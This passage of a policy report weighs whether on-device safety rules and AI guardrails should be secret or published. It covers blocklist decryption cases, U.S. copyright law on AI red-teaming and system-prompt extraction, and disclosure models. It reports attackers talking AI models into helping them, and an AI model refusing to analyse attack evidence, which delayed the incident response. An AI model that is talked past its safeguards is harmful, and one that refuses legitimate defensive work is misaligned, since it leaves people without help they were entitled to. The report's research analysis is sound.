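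But a model's size isn't a reliable guide to what people can do with it. Gemma 4 31B, which also runs on a single card, scored 3.2 on the first program when it had to navigate the code itself. When the researchers gave it the whole program in readable form, it scored 6.8, as high as GPT-5.5 Pro. Gemma is larger than either of Apple's on-device models, but the gap may not last, since Ansari notes that developers keep fitting more capability into models for consumer hardware.

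Many of the harms that phone makers worry about don't require a capable model. A weak model can write a cruel message about a classmate or respond badly to someone who mentions suicide, and a weak agent can send money to the wrong person. The model's capability also matters only for harm that the model itself produces, and not when, for example, a stranger sends a child a nude picture.

### Keeping the decisive check on a server

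A vendor can also run a quick check on the device and a stronger one on a server, where attackers can't copy it. How much this helps depends on how the vendor combines the two checks.

Let d be the share of harmful items that the device's check misses, and s the share that the server's check misses. If their mistakes are independent, the share that gets through is

1 − (1 − d)(1 − s) if the product blocks an item only when both checks object

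d × s if either check can block it

Suppose the device's check misses 30% of harmful items and the server's misses 5%. If the system blocks an item only when both checks flag it, 33.5% of harmful items get through. If one flag is enough, only 1.5% do. If attackers study the device's check until they can always get past it, everything gets through the first design, while the server still stops 95% in the second.

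In 2016, researchers found that Chrome's phishing filter treated a page as phishing only if both the browser and Google's server flagged it, so evading the browser's check was enough to get past the filter. But the design sent Google only the addresses the browser flagged, and it kept false alarms low. If the device wrongly flags 2% of harmless items and the server independently flags 1%, requiring both flags produces false alarms on 0.02% of harmless items, compared with about 3% if either flag is enough.

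The safer combination seriously weakens privacy, because the server has to see every item. Zhang and colleagues note that for an agent that operates a phone, this can mean sending every screen to a remote company, including payments, private messages and medical records. They therefore built their guardrail to run on the phone.

Hybrid designs therefore work best when something has to reach a server anyway. If a phone passes a difficult request to a larger model, the company running that model can check the request on its server. If an agent tries to pay a bill, the bank can examine the payment without seeing the rest of the owner's screens, and an attacker who has read every rule on the phone still has to get past the bank's check.

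However, the bank would have to judge the payment without seeing the message that had tricked the agent several steps earlier. Zhang and colleagues found that safety decisions often depend on such earlier evidence. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the evidence that earlier stages of their own system had gathered, the accuracy of its final check fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. Their test was about whether answers matched the supporting documents, so the loss for payments could be quite different. A phone could send the bank a short summary of what the agent had been doing, but someone who controlled the phone could falsify it.

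When a phone blurs a photo, no server can take over later, so the phone's own check has to be final.

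## What outsiders found in secret filters, and the law on looking

When no server checks a device's decision afterwards, a mistake in its rules remains until somebody notices it and gets the vendor to fix it. Around 2000, parents, schools and libraries were installing web filters on their own computers to keep children away from pornography and other material, and some makers encrypted the lists of blocked sites. A few programmers decrypted the lists to find mistakes and get them fixed, and they reported many. In the United States, their work also raised the question of whether outsiders may legally read such a list.

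### The Cyber Patrol case

Customers of the filter Cyber Patrol could see when it blocked a page, but they couldn't look up what else it would block. In early 2000 Eddy Jansson, from Sweden, and Matthew Skala, from Canada, decrypted its blocklist. Their published account of the work reported mistakes in the list, and they also published a program that let other people read it.

The same release let children switch the filter off, which was the vendor's best argument against it. Parents had paid for a product that their children couldn't easily disable, and showing that a filter's list is wrong doesn't require disabling the filter. The vendor also had reasons to protect the list. A competitor could copy it, and publishing it would direct readers to the sites it blocked, which German authorities later feared would happen with their own list.

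In March 2000, Mattel, the toy company that then owned Cyber Patrol, obtained a temporary court order barring the two authors from offering the program online. The two sides settled before the end of the month. According to a timeline by the privacy group EPIC, *Microsystems Software, Inc. v. Scandinavia Online, et al. the Cyber Patrol Case*, the federal court in Boston issued a permanent injunction on 28 March.

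By then other people had copied the program. Three Americans, Waldo Jaquith, Lindsay Haisley and Bennett Haselton, had posted it on their websites to protest against filtering software. Cyber Patrol sent them subpoenas suggesting that the court's order applied to them too, and they took the program down. The judge declined to say whether the settlement bound them. In September an appeals court ruled that they couldn't challenge the injunction because they weren't parties to the case. Their lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union read the opinion as confirming that the injunction didn't cover them. On 31 October the ACLU (2000) announced that it had advised them to put the program back, though it conceded that some uncertainty remained.

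Mattel had stopped the authors within weeks, but it never got a ruling on whether other critics could publish the program. The three Americans lost several months. The list's errors were particularly relevant during that time because Congress was preparing to require filters in schools and libraries. Haselton said that politicians who recommended the software should see the mistakes.

### What Peacefire's error rates can support

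Haselton, who was 21, also ran Peacefire, a website he had founded to defend the free speech of people under 18. Peacefire decrypted the lists of two other filters, I-Gear and X-Stop, and looked at the blocked pages on ".edu" sites, which mostly belong to American universities. It reported that between 68% and 76% of these pages should not have been blocked.

The ACLU's announcement gives the percentages but not the number of pages or how Peacefire chose them. Both figures are multiples of 4%, so they would fit samples as small as 25 pages. If Peacefire judged 50 randomly chosen pages for each filter, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, and mistakes would still make up more than half of the blocked ".edu" pages. If it chose the pages in some other way, nobody can calculate a margin. Peacefire also opposed filters and decided what counted as a mistake, so the vendors might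 have counted fewer mistakes on the same pages.

The figures give the share of blocked pages that were harmless. They don't show that the filters blocked most university pages, because the share of all harmless pages that were blocked could have been tiny.

They also can't be applied to the rest of the web. Suppose a filter catches 80% of pornographic pages and wrongly blocks one harmless page in a thousand. On a million university pages, of which 500 are pornographic, it would block 400 pornographic pages and about 1,000 harmless ones, so 71% of its blocks would be mistakes. On a million pages elsewhere, of which 50,000 are pornographic, it would block 40,000 pornographic pages and 950 harmless ones, so only about 2% would be mistakes. The filter is equally accurate in both places, but a larger share of its blocks are mistakes on the university pages because far fewer of them are pornographic.

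The figures do support the narrower claim that a page these filters blocked on a university site was probably harmless, at least by Peacefire's standards. A school could reasonably have used this information, for example by exempting university sites from the filter.

Peacefire could hardly have measured this without the lists, which showed it which pages were blocked. Citizen Lab later had to study Apple's engraving filter by trial and error.

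### A temporary right to read blocklists

Mattel relied on ordinary copyright law. The part of American law that now matters most to people who read hidden rules took effect later that year. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, generally bans circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes decrypting a work, or otherwise bypassing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure controls access if, in ordinary use, people need to apply some information or process, such as a password or a key, to get in.

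Congress worried that the ban might stop people from using works lawfully, so it created a procedure for temporary exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides which ones to grant, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban harms lawful uses of a particular class of works, or probably will within three years.

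The first round, in October 2000, produced only two exemptions, and one covered lists of websites blocked by filtering software. The Copyright Office reasoned that reproducing such a list to criticize it could be fair use, which American copyright law permits. It cited the Cyber Patrol case as evidence that people wanted to do this.

The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2003 but narrowed it to exclude lists that served only to protect computers from damage or to stop unwanted email. Roughly, this let outsiders decrypt rules that restrict what people can read, but not rules that protect them. The exemption lapsed in 2006. Supporters then had to prove their case again in each round, and they had offered little new evidence that anyone still needed it. The exemption could therefore lapse without any official deciding that blocklists should be secret. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions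 to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the exemptions open to renewal in the current round, and none of them concerns blocked websites.

Even while it lasted, the exemption would have protected Jansson and Skala only partly. Section 1201 separately bans supplying others with circumvention tools, and the three-yearly exemptions don't lift that ban. NTIA warned in its 2024 letter to the Register, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works*, that most people entitled to an exemption can't use it without someone else's help. A skilled auditor may therefore be able to decrypt a list lawfully and report its errors, but could break the law by giving parents the program they would need to check the list themselves.

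### Why the Copyright Office refused AI researchers in 2024

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption from Section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters, including the security company HackerOne and academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford, widened the request to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful outputs. They said AI companies were suspending the accounts of people who tested their models, and that the threat of lawsuits under Section 1201 made researchers more afraid.

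Opponents of an exemption for AI research included the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, and these bodies worried that the exemption would also let people break the encryption on films.

The Register advised against the exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She accepted that the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright law, but concluded for two reasons that Section 1201 wasn't the obstacle to it.

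One was practical. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a researcher's account whatever the law on circumvention, and an exemption wouldn't make it reopen the account. The other was that the research methods in the evidence probably didn't count as circumvention in the first place. The Register went through three obstacles that the researchers had described:

- **Accounts.** A login system does control access, and breaking into one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers had used valid accounts in ways the company's terms forbade, or opened new ones after a suspension. Most district courts that have considered the matter have held that using valid credentials without permission isn't circumvention.
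- **Rate limits.** A limit on the number of queries doesn't ask the user for a key or any other information. It only requires them to slow down. A researcher who spaces out their queries is complying with the limit.
- **Guardrails.** An access control keeps people out until they supply what it requires, whereas an almost endless variety of prompts passes through a guardrail. The Register added that a prompt written to get past a safeguard doesn't appear to go through different processing from any other prompt.

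She also noted that a guardrail's boundary can be blurred. In one test with 200 requests, a moderation tool blocked 97 to 99% of the harmful ones and 2 to 5% of the helpful ones. On this reasoning, Section 1201 gives less protection to safety rules that are less like locks.

She thought further training that weakens a model's safeguards probably falls outside the ban too, partly because people can cause the same damage by accident. She also thought an unnecessary exemption might even do harm by implying that similar research without one was illegal.

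IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported on 25 October 2024 that the final rule left out the exemption. The Register stressed that such refusals were not a judgement on the merits of the research. Her explanation gives researchers some comfort, but it is an official's reading of the law on particular evidence, so a company could still sue and a court could disagree with her.

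### Where NTIA disagreed

NTIA agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits. It argued that if opening a new account after a suspension counted as circumvention, ordinary disputes between websites and their users could become federal cases, possibly criminal ones.

NTIA took a different view of some guardrails, particularly those that hide a system prompt. The operator of an AI service writes these instructions, so copyright may protect them, and the operator may train the model not to reveal them. NTIA concluded that a researcher who used a specially written prompt to obtain them would be circumventing an access control. The Register replied that the prompting described in the evidence was unlikely to count as circumvention.

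NTIA and the Register also disagreed about what counts as evidence of harm. NTIA gave weight to an open letter in which more than 350 researchers complained that the fear of account suspensions and legal action discouraged independent testing. The Register wanted examples of research that people had abandoned or avoided because of Section 1201, and found none. One team had cut back its tests of a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu because Baidu suspended accounts. The image service Midjourney had twice banned an artist, who opened new accounts, but there was no sign that Midjourney had threatened a claim under Section 1201.

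The Register's demand is understandable, since she has to decide on the evidence people submit. But researchers who drop an idea after talking to a lawyer rarely publish anything about it, so this kind of harm is hard to document. The blocklist exemption had ended because of a similar lack of evidence.

NTIA suggested a compromise based on an existing exemption, which lets people circumvent access controls for good-faith research into security flaws. It thought the Office could read "security or safety" broadly enough to include some research on biased or harmful outputs. The Register declined, partly because nobody had asked for this through the proper procedure. She also pointed out that the exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, so it wouldn't help people who test a company's servers without permission.

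### What this means for rules on a phone

That last objection doesn't apply to somebody who has bought a phone, because they acquired the device lawfully and no company can stop their tests by closing an account. In this respect, the law is more favorable to people who study on-device AI than to people who study an online service.

However, the Register's reassurance applied to online services. She acknowledged that the proposed exemption could have covered phones, televisions and operating systems, but the researchers had given no examples of studying AI built into such devices. They had cited research on open-weight models, but no case in which Section 1201 had hindered that research. She therefore limited her analysis to models on companies' servers.

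Her reasoning about prompts probably also applies to someone who types test messages into their own phone, but it doesn't apply to someone who decrypts a file, because the statute names decryption as a form of circumvention. The table shows how Section 1201 probably applies to several things an auditor might do. No court has ruled on safety rules for on-device AI, so its entries are inferences from the statute and the two agencies' views.

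| What the auditor does | Likely position under Section 1201 |
|---|---|
| Tests messages or pictures on their own phone | Outside the ban |
| Reads a rule from publicly distributed, unencrypted files | Outside the ban, because there is no access control to get past |
| Decrypts a rule to look for a security flaw | Within the ban, but the security research exemption may apply |
| Decrypts a rule to look for bias or overblocking | Within the ban, and it is unclear whether any exemption applies |
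| Gives other people a program that decrypts the rule | At risk under the separate ban on tools, even if the auditor's own research is exempt |

A vendor that encrypts a word list may therefore gain a legal advantage even if the encryption is technically weak. InfoGuard's researchers soon got past Palo Alto Networks' encryption, but the law treats that kind of work differently from reading Elastic's open rules. A journalist who wanted to know which political phrases a keyboard leaves out of its suggestions would have a harder time claiming the same exemption as InfoGuard, which was looking for security flaws.

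The vendor would still have to show that copyright protects what it encrypted. The U.S. Copyright Office treated blocklists as compilations in 2000, and copyright can protect a compilation if somebody made creative choices in selecting its entries. Protection for a classifier's weights is more doubtful. The Office wrote in 2024 that nobody had settled whether copyright covers generative AI models.

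An exemption also protects people only from Section 1201. A vendor might still sue an auditor for breaking a licence agreement, or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The supporters of the 2024 proposal acknowledged this in their draft.

### The cycle that ends in 2027

The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions were due on 24 August 2026. On 28 October the Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition and will go through the full procedure. Renewal is much easier than it was when the blocklist exemption lapsed, and people who study security flaws will probably keep their exemption until October 2030.

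The Office has sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions, together with the medical one, into ten classes. Its summary names only Class 8, on repairing computer-controlled products, so it doesn't show whether AI researchers' case will be considered again. Supporters of each class have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. Opponents can respond until 22 February 2027, and supporters can reply until 22 March. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, supporters of an exemption for it will ordinarily have to wait for the following cycle, unless Congress changes the law.

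Supporters who get a hearing should probably present the evidence that was missing in 2024, including examples from phones and other devices. Some examples existed by 2026, since outsiders had read Apple's email filters and keyboard list and found entries that were hard to defend. Supporters would also need to show that Section 1201 had discouraged such work, and a published discovery tends to suggest the opposite.

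Companies are also using anti-circumvention law in related disputes. In *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Stoltz (2026) criticizes one such lawsuit, brought by the discussion site Reddit against SerpAPI and the AI company Perplexity. He argues that blocking access to the open web threatens research and journalism. The defendants are companies rather than auditors, but a broad ruling for Reddit could make researchers who use automated tools to collect data more nervous.

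### What European law allows

A European Union directive on computer programs lets anyone with the right to use a program observe, study and test how it works while running it normally, and a contract can't take this right away. That covers an auditor who feeds test messages to a filter and records the results.

Decompiling, which means turning a compiled program back into something close to its source code, is more restricted. The directive allows it without the vendor's permission when it is indispensable for making another program work with the original, and forbids using the results for other purposes. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works, but only as far as necessary and within any relevant contract terms. An owner whose phone blocked harmless pictures because of a malfunction might be able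 to rely on this ruling, but an auditor who wanted to publish a list of politically awkward entries would struggle to, especially if the vendor had included them deliberately.

The EU's Digital Services Act also gives researchers a way to get data without breaking a product's protections. Regulators can approve researchers who study risks to society, and very large online platforms and search engines must then give them access to relevant data. A company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or create serious security problems. But the duty covers only these large online services, not a phone's keyboard or nudity filter, so an auditor generally can't use it to request the rules that a phone maker ships on the device.

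## Whether disclosure helps attackers more than auditors

Auditors can rarely force a phone maker to hand over its safety rules, so vendors mostly decide what to publish. The messaging app Signal's developers publish nearly all of their code but keep their spam prevention closed, because spammers "would just read it and adjust their tactics". Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023), in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, quote this as an example of the need for secrecy conflicting with a legitimate need for transparency. Elastic, by contrast, publishes its detection rules because it expects attackers to get them anyway. Both companies face attackers who adapt, so their disagreement must come from different assumptions about those attackers and about the people who might help.

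### The case for secrecy

Keeping a rule secret helps only if attackers don't already know it. They don't know a new phishing filter's rules on its first day, but they can guess most of a list of slurs. Publishing a rule gives new information only to attackers who would not have guessed it, worked it out by testing, or extracted it.

The vendor also has to be able to keep the secret. The history of copy protection suggests that an expert will eventually read almost anything that ships to millions of people. Legal threats can also draw attention to the secret. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson describes how Citibank went to court in 2003 to stop him and two colleagues from reporting weaknesses in cash machine systems. The researchers responded by publishing their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than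 110,000 times. But a vendor that frequently replaces its rules may need to keep each version secret for only a few weeks.

Attackers must also gain something from reading the rule. The researchers who read Chrome's phishing filter got all 100 of their test pages past it, so the gain can be large. Real attacks on software also suggest that publication can help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that disclosing a software flaw in full, rather than in a more limited way, raised the risk of a first attack, and that attacks then spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. Information Security Buzz's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reported that the kits criminals used to infect computers mostly reused techniques from publicly released code.

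A software flaw is more useful to an attacker than a safety rule, though. Reading about a flaw may teach an attacker how to break in, but an attacker who has read a rule still has to write a scam that avoids it and fools people. Many attackers don't even need to know the rule. In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, an analysis of logs that attackers had left behind, found that most had persuaded AI models to help them without any sophisticated technique. Hiding a guardrail's wording protects very little if the guardrail is that easy to get past. Secrecy matters more for a rule that stops most ordinary attempts, because attackers then have a reason to find out how it works.

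A vendor's engineers can read every rule and know the product better than outsiders do, but their access doesn't give them a reason to reread the rules. Apple's staff could have noticed at any time that the keyboard list blocked "illegal immunization", and Palo Alto Networks' staff could have noticed the broad exception in Cortex XDR. These cases weaken the assumption, made by people who favour secrecy, that the vendor can find its own mistakes.

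### The case for publication

People who favour publication assume that somebody will read what the vendor publishes. Anderson questions the open-source saying that many eyes make all bugs shallow. He points out that testing is boring and that volunteers generally fix only the failures that irritate them, and he doubts that they examine the dullest parts of Linux as closely as a hostile government might. A word list from Apple will attract readers because so many people use its keyboard, but the only person to read a small app's list may be someone who wants to get past it.

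For disclosure to help auditors, readers also have to find mistakes that matter. They have found such mistakes in several of the lists they have opened, though this record is probably biased because a researcher who finds nothing wrong has little to publish. Some mistaken blocks do serious damage. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that in July 2026, during a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, the company's main cloud-based language model refused to analyse evidence of the attack. This delayed the company's response. If Hugging Face had known in advance what the guardrail would block, it could have had another model ready.

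Then the vendor has to correct the mistake. In Anderson's experience, security companies often keep quiet about flaws and repair them only when publicity forces them to. He once gave a vendor time to fix a flaw before he published it, and the vendor's departments spent the whole period arguing over which was to blame. This supports publication, since a company can easily ignore a private report. But publicity doesn't always work. In another case, vendors told their customers that some published attacks were "not important", and the customers did nothing.

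The vendor also has to correct the mistake before attackers can make much use of it. A phone maker can remove a bad entry from a word list within days. Retraining a classifier may take much longer, and in the meantime the vendor has disclosed a weakness it can't yet fix.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to reconcile the computer security experts' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships." He argued that each is right in some circumstances, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The table below applies the four resulting cases to rules on a device.

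| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a screen-time limit that the child already knows | Open source: a keyboard's list of phrases it won't suggest |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: this week's spam patterns | Information sharing: a broad exception in a virus scanner |

The vendor should publish its safety rules in the open-source case and keep them secret in the military case. The information-sharing case is harder because disclosure helps both attackers and auditors, and the vendor has to estimate which group gains more.

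Swire attributes the difference between armies and computers mainly to how often an attacker can try. Secrecy works best against a first attack, such as a raid on a base whose defences the enemy has never seen. It works much less well when attackers can make many easy attempts and learn from each one. His examples are firewalls, encryption and mass-market software. Attackers can also tell one another what they have learned, a problem he had raised in a 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*.

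Safety rules on a phone are mass-market software, so anyone who buys the phone can test them privately. Under Swire's model, this is a reason to publish them. Swire makes an exception for surveillance, which depends on hiding its methods from the people being watched. Game companies keep some of that secrecy by delaying bans, which makes it harder for cheaters to tell what gave them away. A phone has to blur a picture immediately, so a tester can see at once what triggers the rule.

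It is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attempt, as Swire agreed in a reply on security expert Adam Shostack's blog. He also accepted that there is less reason for secrecy if attackers need only a good enough weakness, not the best one. Spammers are usually in that position.

Swire says the open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences, and spreads good defences to other people. The third assumption fits phones badly. A programmer who learns of a flaw in open-source software can repair their own copy and share the repair, but an iPhone owner who finds a mistake in Apple's keyboard list can't change Apple's signed file and has to persuade Apple to correct it.

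Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when informing them also informs attackers, and when no central authority can put the defences in place. Like an army, a phone maker does not meet the last two conditions, because it can brief its own engineers privately and update every supported phone.

Soldiers and generals usually agree on what counts as a better defence. But someone who objects to a political phrase on a blocklist wants the vendor to block less, which the vendor may not consider an improvement. Because the vendor controls the list, it can leave the phrase there.

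Vendors can also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which Swire's follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, considers separately from security. A company that worries about a rival copying its classifier or a journalist asking about its word list will probably find it easier to say that it is worried about attackers.

### Anderson's ideal case

In 2002 Anderson proved that, under ideal conditions, opening a system to inspection makes it neither easier nor harder to attack in the long run.

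His proof starts from a known pattern in software testing. Testers find the obvious bugs quickly, and each remaining bug takes longer to find. After t hours of testing and repair, the rate at which the remaining bugs cause failures is roughly

K / t

where K depends on how good the program was to begin with.

Suppose that hiding the program's code makes every bug λ times harder to find. Attackers now work λ times more slowly, which looks like a gain for secrecy. But the defenders also worked more slowly, so their t hours of testing were worth only t/λ hours and they left more bugs behind. The rate at which attackers succeed is therefore

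(1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t

which is the same as before. If λ is 5 and the defenders have tested for 1,000 hours, their work is worth only 200 hours of open testing. The program has five times the failure rate it would otherwise have had, and this exactly cancels the attackers' fivefold loss of speed.

Anderson allowed that openness can matter. His result assumes that a system has many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that the vendor fixes each one immediately once found. He compared it to an economics theorem that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money. Real auctions raise very different amounts, and the theorem helps economists work out why.

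Keeping a safety rule secret probably doesn't slow attackers and testers equally. The vendor's own staff can read a hidden rule, so if they did all the testing, secrecy would slow only the attackers, and with λ at 5 it would cut the rate of successful attacks to a fifth. But secrecy can slow outside auditors more than attackers, because some attackers will decrypt a rule whatever the law says, while a careful auditor may limit themselves to testing it from outside. Suppose outsiders do all the testing, and secrecy makes them five times slower but attackers only twice as slow. The same formula then gives (1/2) × K / (t/5), or 2.5 times as many successful attacks as with an open rule. Secrecy is therefore riskier for a vendor that relies heavily on outsiders to find its mistakes.

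Attackers and auditors also tend to look for different mistakes. A scammer wants to know what the filter misses, while an auditor may look for harmless messages that it blocks. Unblocking those messages doesn't make the scammer's job harder, but it helps the people who send and receive them, a benefit that Anderson's formula leaves out.

The assumption that bugs are independent fits classifiers poorly. If altering a picture in some way fools a nudity classifier, the same alteration will often work on many other pictures. Anderson warns that related bugs can make a system brittle, and he gives the example of the processors that protect bank card PINs. These had existed for about twenty years with little attention from outside the payment industry. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. A vendor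 could cite the twenty years without published attacks as a reason for secrecy, but throughout that time banks relied on processors that were much weaker than they thought.

Attackers can have the advantage even when bugs are independent, if there are enough of them. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker can expect to find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of finding that bug first. A large classifier may well have this many weaknesses. If so, publishing its weights helps an attacker who needs one weakness much more than it helps an auditor who hopes to remove them all. A word list of a few thousand entries is different, because a few patient readers can check every line.

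Vendors don't fix bugs immediately. Anderson cites research showing that IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported it. He also mentions security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that disclosing a flaw may do net harm if the program has so many independent flaws that fixing one hardly makes it safer, because anyone who hasn't installed the fix becomes an easy target.

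### When hiding a rule makes its decisions worse

Besides attackers and auditors, some people try to work out a rule just so they can change their behavior to get a favorable decision. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that secrecy can make a classifier less accurate when these people guess the rule wrong.

The main example is a bank that decides who gets a loan. Applicants may raise their scores in ways unrelated to whether they will repay, such as holding several credit cards. A bank that expects this can require a higher score, one that qualified applicants can still reach but unqualified ones can't.

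In an invented example, everyone with a true score of at least 60 deserves a loan, and anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points. The bank therefore approves only scores of 70 or more. If it publishes this cutoff, everyone between 60 and 70 raises their score to 70, and the bank makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the bank keeps the cutoff secret and applicants guess that it is 68. Those between 60 and 68 raise their scores to 68, and those between 68 and 70 do nothing because they think they already qualify. A guess that is only two points too low thus leads the bank to wrongly refuse everyone between 60 and 70.

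Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the bank's real rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess at it. The term err(f, f̂) is the share of people the bank misjudges when they respond to the guess, and err(f, f) is the share it misjudges when they know the rule. The researchers proved that the bank misjudges more people when it hides the rule if those it would approve under a published rule but refuse under a hidden one make up more than 2 × err(f, f) of the population.

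They tested this on 20,222 loan requests from the lending website Prosper, using simulated applicants who learned about the rule from other people's results. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. Applicants with few social connections were more likely to be harmed. One had good enough finances for a loan, but nearly everyone she knew had been refused, so she guessed the rule wrongly. She changed her finances to fit her guess, and the simulated bank turned her down.

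According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), Ghalme and colleagues were the first to show that a classifier's owner can reduce its errors by releasing it in full. But their result depends on a bank that designs its rule for people who know it and then hides it from them. A bank that could predict people's guesses about the rule would do better. Ghalme and colleagues also constructed a case in which secrecy improved accuracy. Their test measured agreement with Prosper's own risk grades, not whether people repaid their loans.

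The result applies to a safety rule only if honest people change their behaviour to satisfy it. App developers do this when they reword harmless requests that Apple's guardrails have blocked. A charity might do it if its appeals kept landing in the spam folder. Both could waste a lot of effort if they guess the rule wrong. But hardly anyone edits a holiday photo to satisfy a nudity filter, and nearly everyone who redesigns a page to get past a phishing filter is a criminal, whom the vendor wants to guess wrong.

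Ghalme and colleagues also assume that people learn from a random sample of other people's results. A developer with a phone can choose what to test, so they should be able to guess the rule more accurately than a borrower who has only heard what happened to some friends. Secrecy therefore harms honest people less, but attackers can run the same tests.

### A worked comparison

A vendor deciding whether to publish a rule needs to weigh the harm done by attackers who would not otherwise have learned it against the value of correcting mistakes that would have remained if outsiders couldn't read it. This comparison excludes attackers who already know the rule and mistakes the vendor would have corrected anyway.

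Consider a hypothetical filter that blocks scam messages on phones. All the numbers below are invented.

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Scam messages sent to users each year | 100 million |
| Share sent by scammers who would learn the rule only if the vendor published it | 5% |
| Rise in these scammers' success rate once they know the rule | 30 percentage points |
| Average loss from each extra scam message that gets through | $1 |
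| Harmless messages wrongly blocked each year | 20 million |
| Share the vendor would stop blocking only because outsiders read the rule | 25% |
| Average cost of a wrongly blocked message | $0.40 |

The yearly harm from publishing is 100 million × 5% × 30% × $1, or $1.5 million. The yearly benefit is 20 million × 25% × $0.40, or $2 million, so publishing has a net benefit of $500,000 a year.

If newly informed scammers sent 10% of scam messages instead of 5%, the harm would be $3 million and secrecy would be better by $1 million. The break-even share is just under 7%. Other inputs could also change the answer. Halving the cost of a wrongly blocked message would do so, but the vendor can estimate that cost by asking its users. The share of scam messages sent by newly informed scammers is much harder to estimate, and could plausibly be anything from almost none to most of them.

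How much disclosure helps attackers depends heavily on how well the vendor has hidden the rule. If criminals have already extracted it, publishing it tells them almost nothing new, and secrecy now mainly keeps auditors out. If the rule runs in trusted hardware and changes every week, publishing it could help attackers a lot. Vendors should therefore be most willing to publish the rules they have protected worst.

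The totals also leave out who is harmed. The people who lose money to scammers may not be the ones whose messages the filter wrongly blocks, and delivering one person's newsletter doesn't make up for another person losing their savings. A vendor might therefore give more weight to severe losses than a simple sum does.

For some rules, the decision to publish is easy. Nobody was trying to get past Apple's keyboard list, so publishing it would have done almost no harm, and a few corrected entries would have justified it. Hashes of child abuse images are a much harder case. The vendor has a strong reason not to publish a readable list, because collectors could check their own pictures against it, but outsiders also have a strong reason to check the list, because a wrong entry could lead to a false accusation.

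### What a vendor could publish

A vendor can publish some details of a safety rule and withhold others. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, a reply to an article about Swire's paper, objected that supporters of disclosure had never asked for every detail. The main options for a safety rule are as follows.

| What the vendor publishes | What auditors gain | What attackers gain |
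|---|---|---|
| Purpose and categories | A standard for judging whether a block was justified | Almost nothing |
| Error rates | A way to compare products, languages and groups of users | A rough idea of where the rule is weakest |
| Thresholds | Evidence of how cautious the vendor chose to be | Little, unless they also have the classifier |
| Full text of lists and instructions | Individual mistakes, omissions and signs of bias | A guide to what to avoid, including any gaps |
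| Classifier weights | The ability to test and study the classifier privately | The same ability, used to find inputs that fool it |

Vendors have little excuse for hiding a rule's purpose and categories. Nobody can prove overblocking if the vendor never states what the rule is for. If app developers knew that Apple's guardrails covered politics and how Apple defined politics, they could at least tell whether blocking a mention of the capital of France was a mistake.

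Error rates are probably the most neglected item to disclose. Users would learn more about a classifier from its error rates than from its weights, and the rates reveal very little about how to fool it. *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* (2023), a survey of research on moderating encrypted messages, found that machine-learning methods typically flagged between 1% and 10% of harmless items. Methods that looked for exact matches wrongly flagged almost none, but were the easiest to evade. A person who receives 50 harmless messages a day would have one wrongly flagged every two days at an error rate of 1%, and five a day at 10%. These figures come from research systems. Commercial products may do better, but users can't know unless vendors publish their error rates.

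A useful report would include both the harmful items the rule misses and the harmless ones it blocks, because a vendor can reduce either by accepting more of the other. It would also give figures for each language, because an overall error rate of 1% could hide a rate of 10% in a language that one user in fifty speaks.

The balance varies most for the full text of a list. A vendor could publish a list that is easy to guess or that nobody wants to get past. It has more reason to withhold a list of recent scam patterns, at least until they are out of date. Weights are usually the riskiest thing to publish because an attacker needs to find only one flaw, as Anderson's example of a million bugs illustrates. Few auditors could do much with the weights that they couldn't do by testing the classifier on a phone.

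### Checking a rule without publishing it

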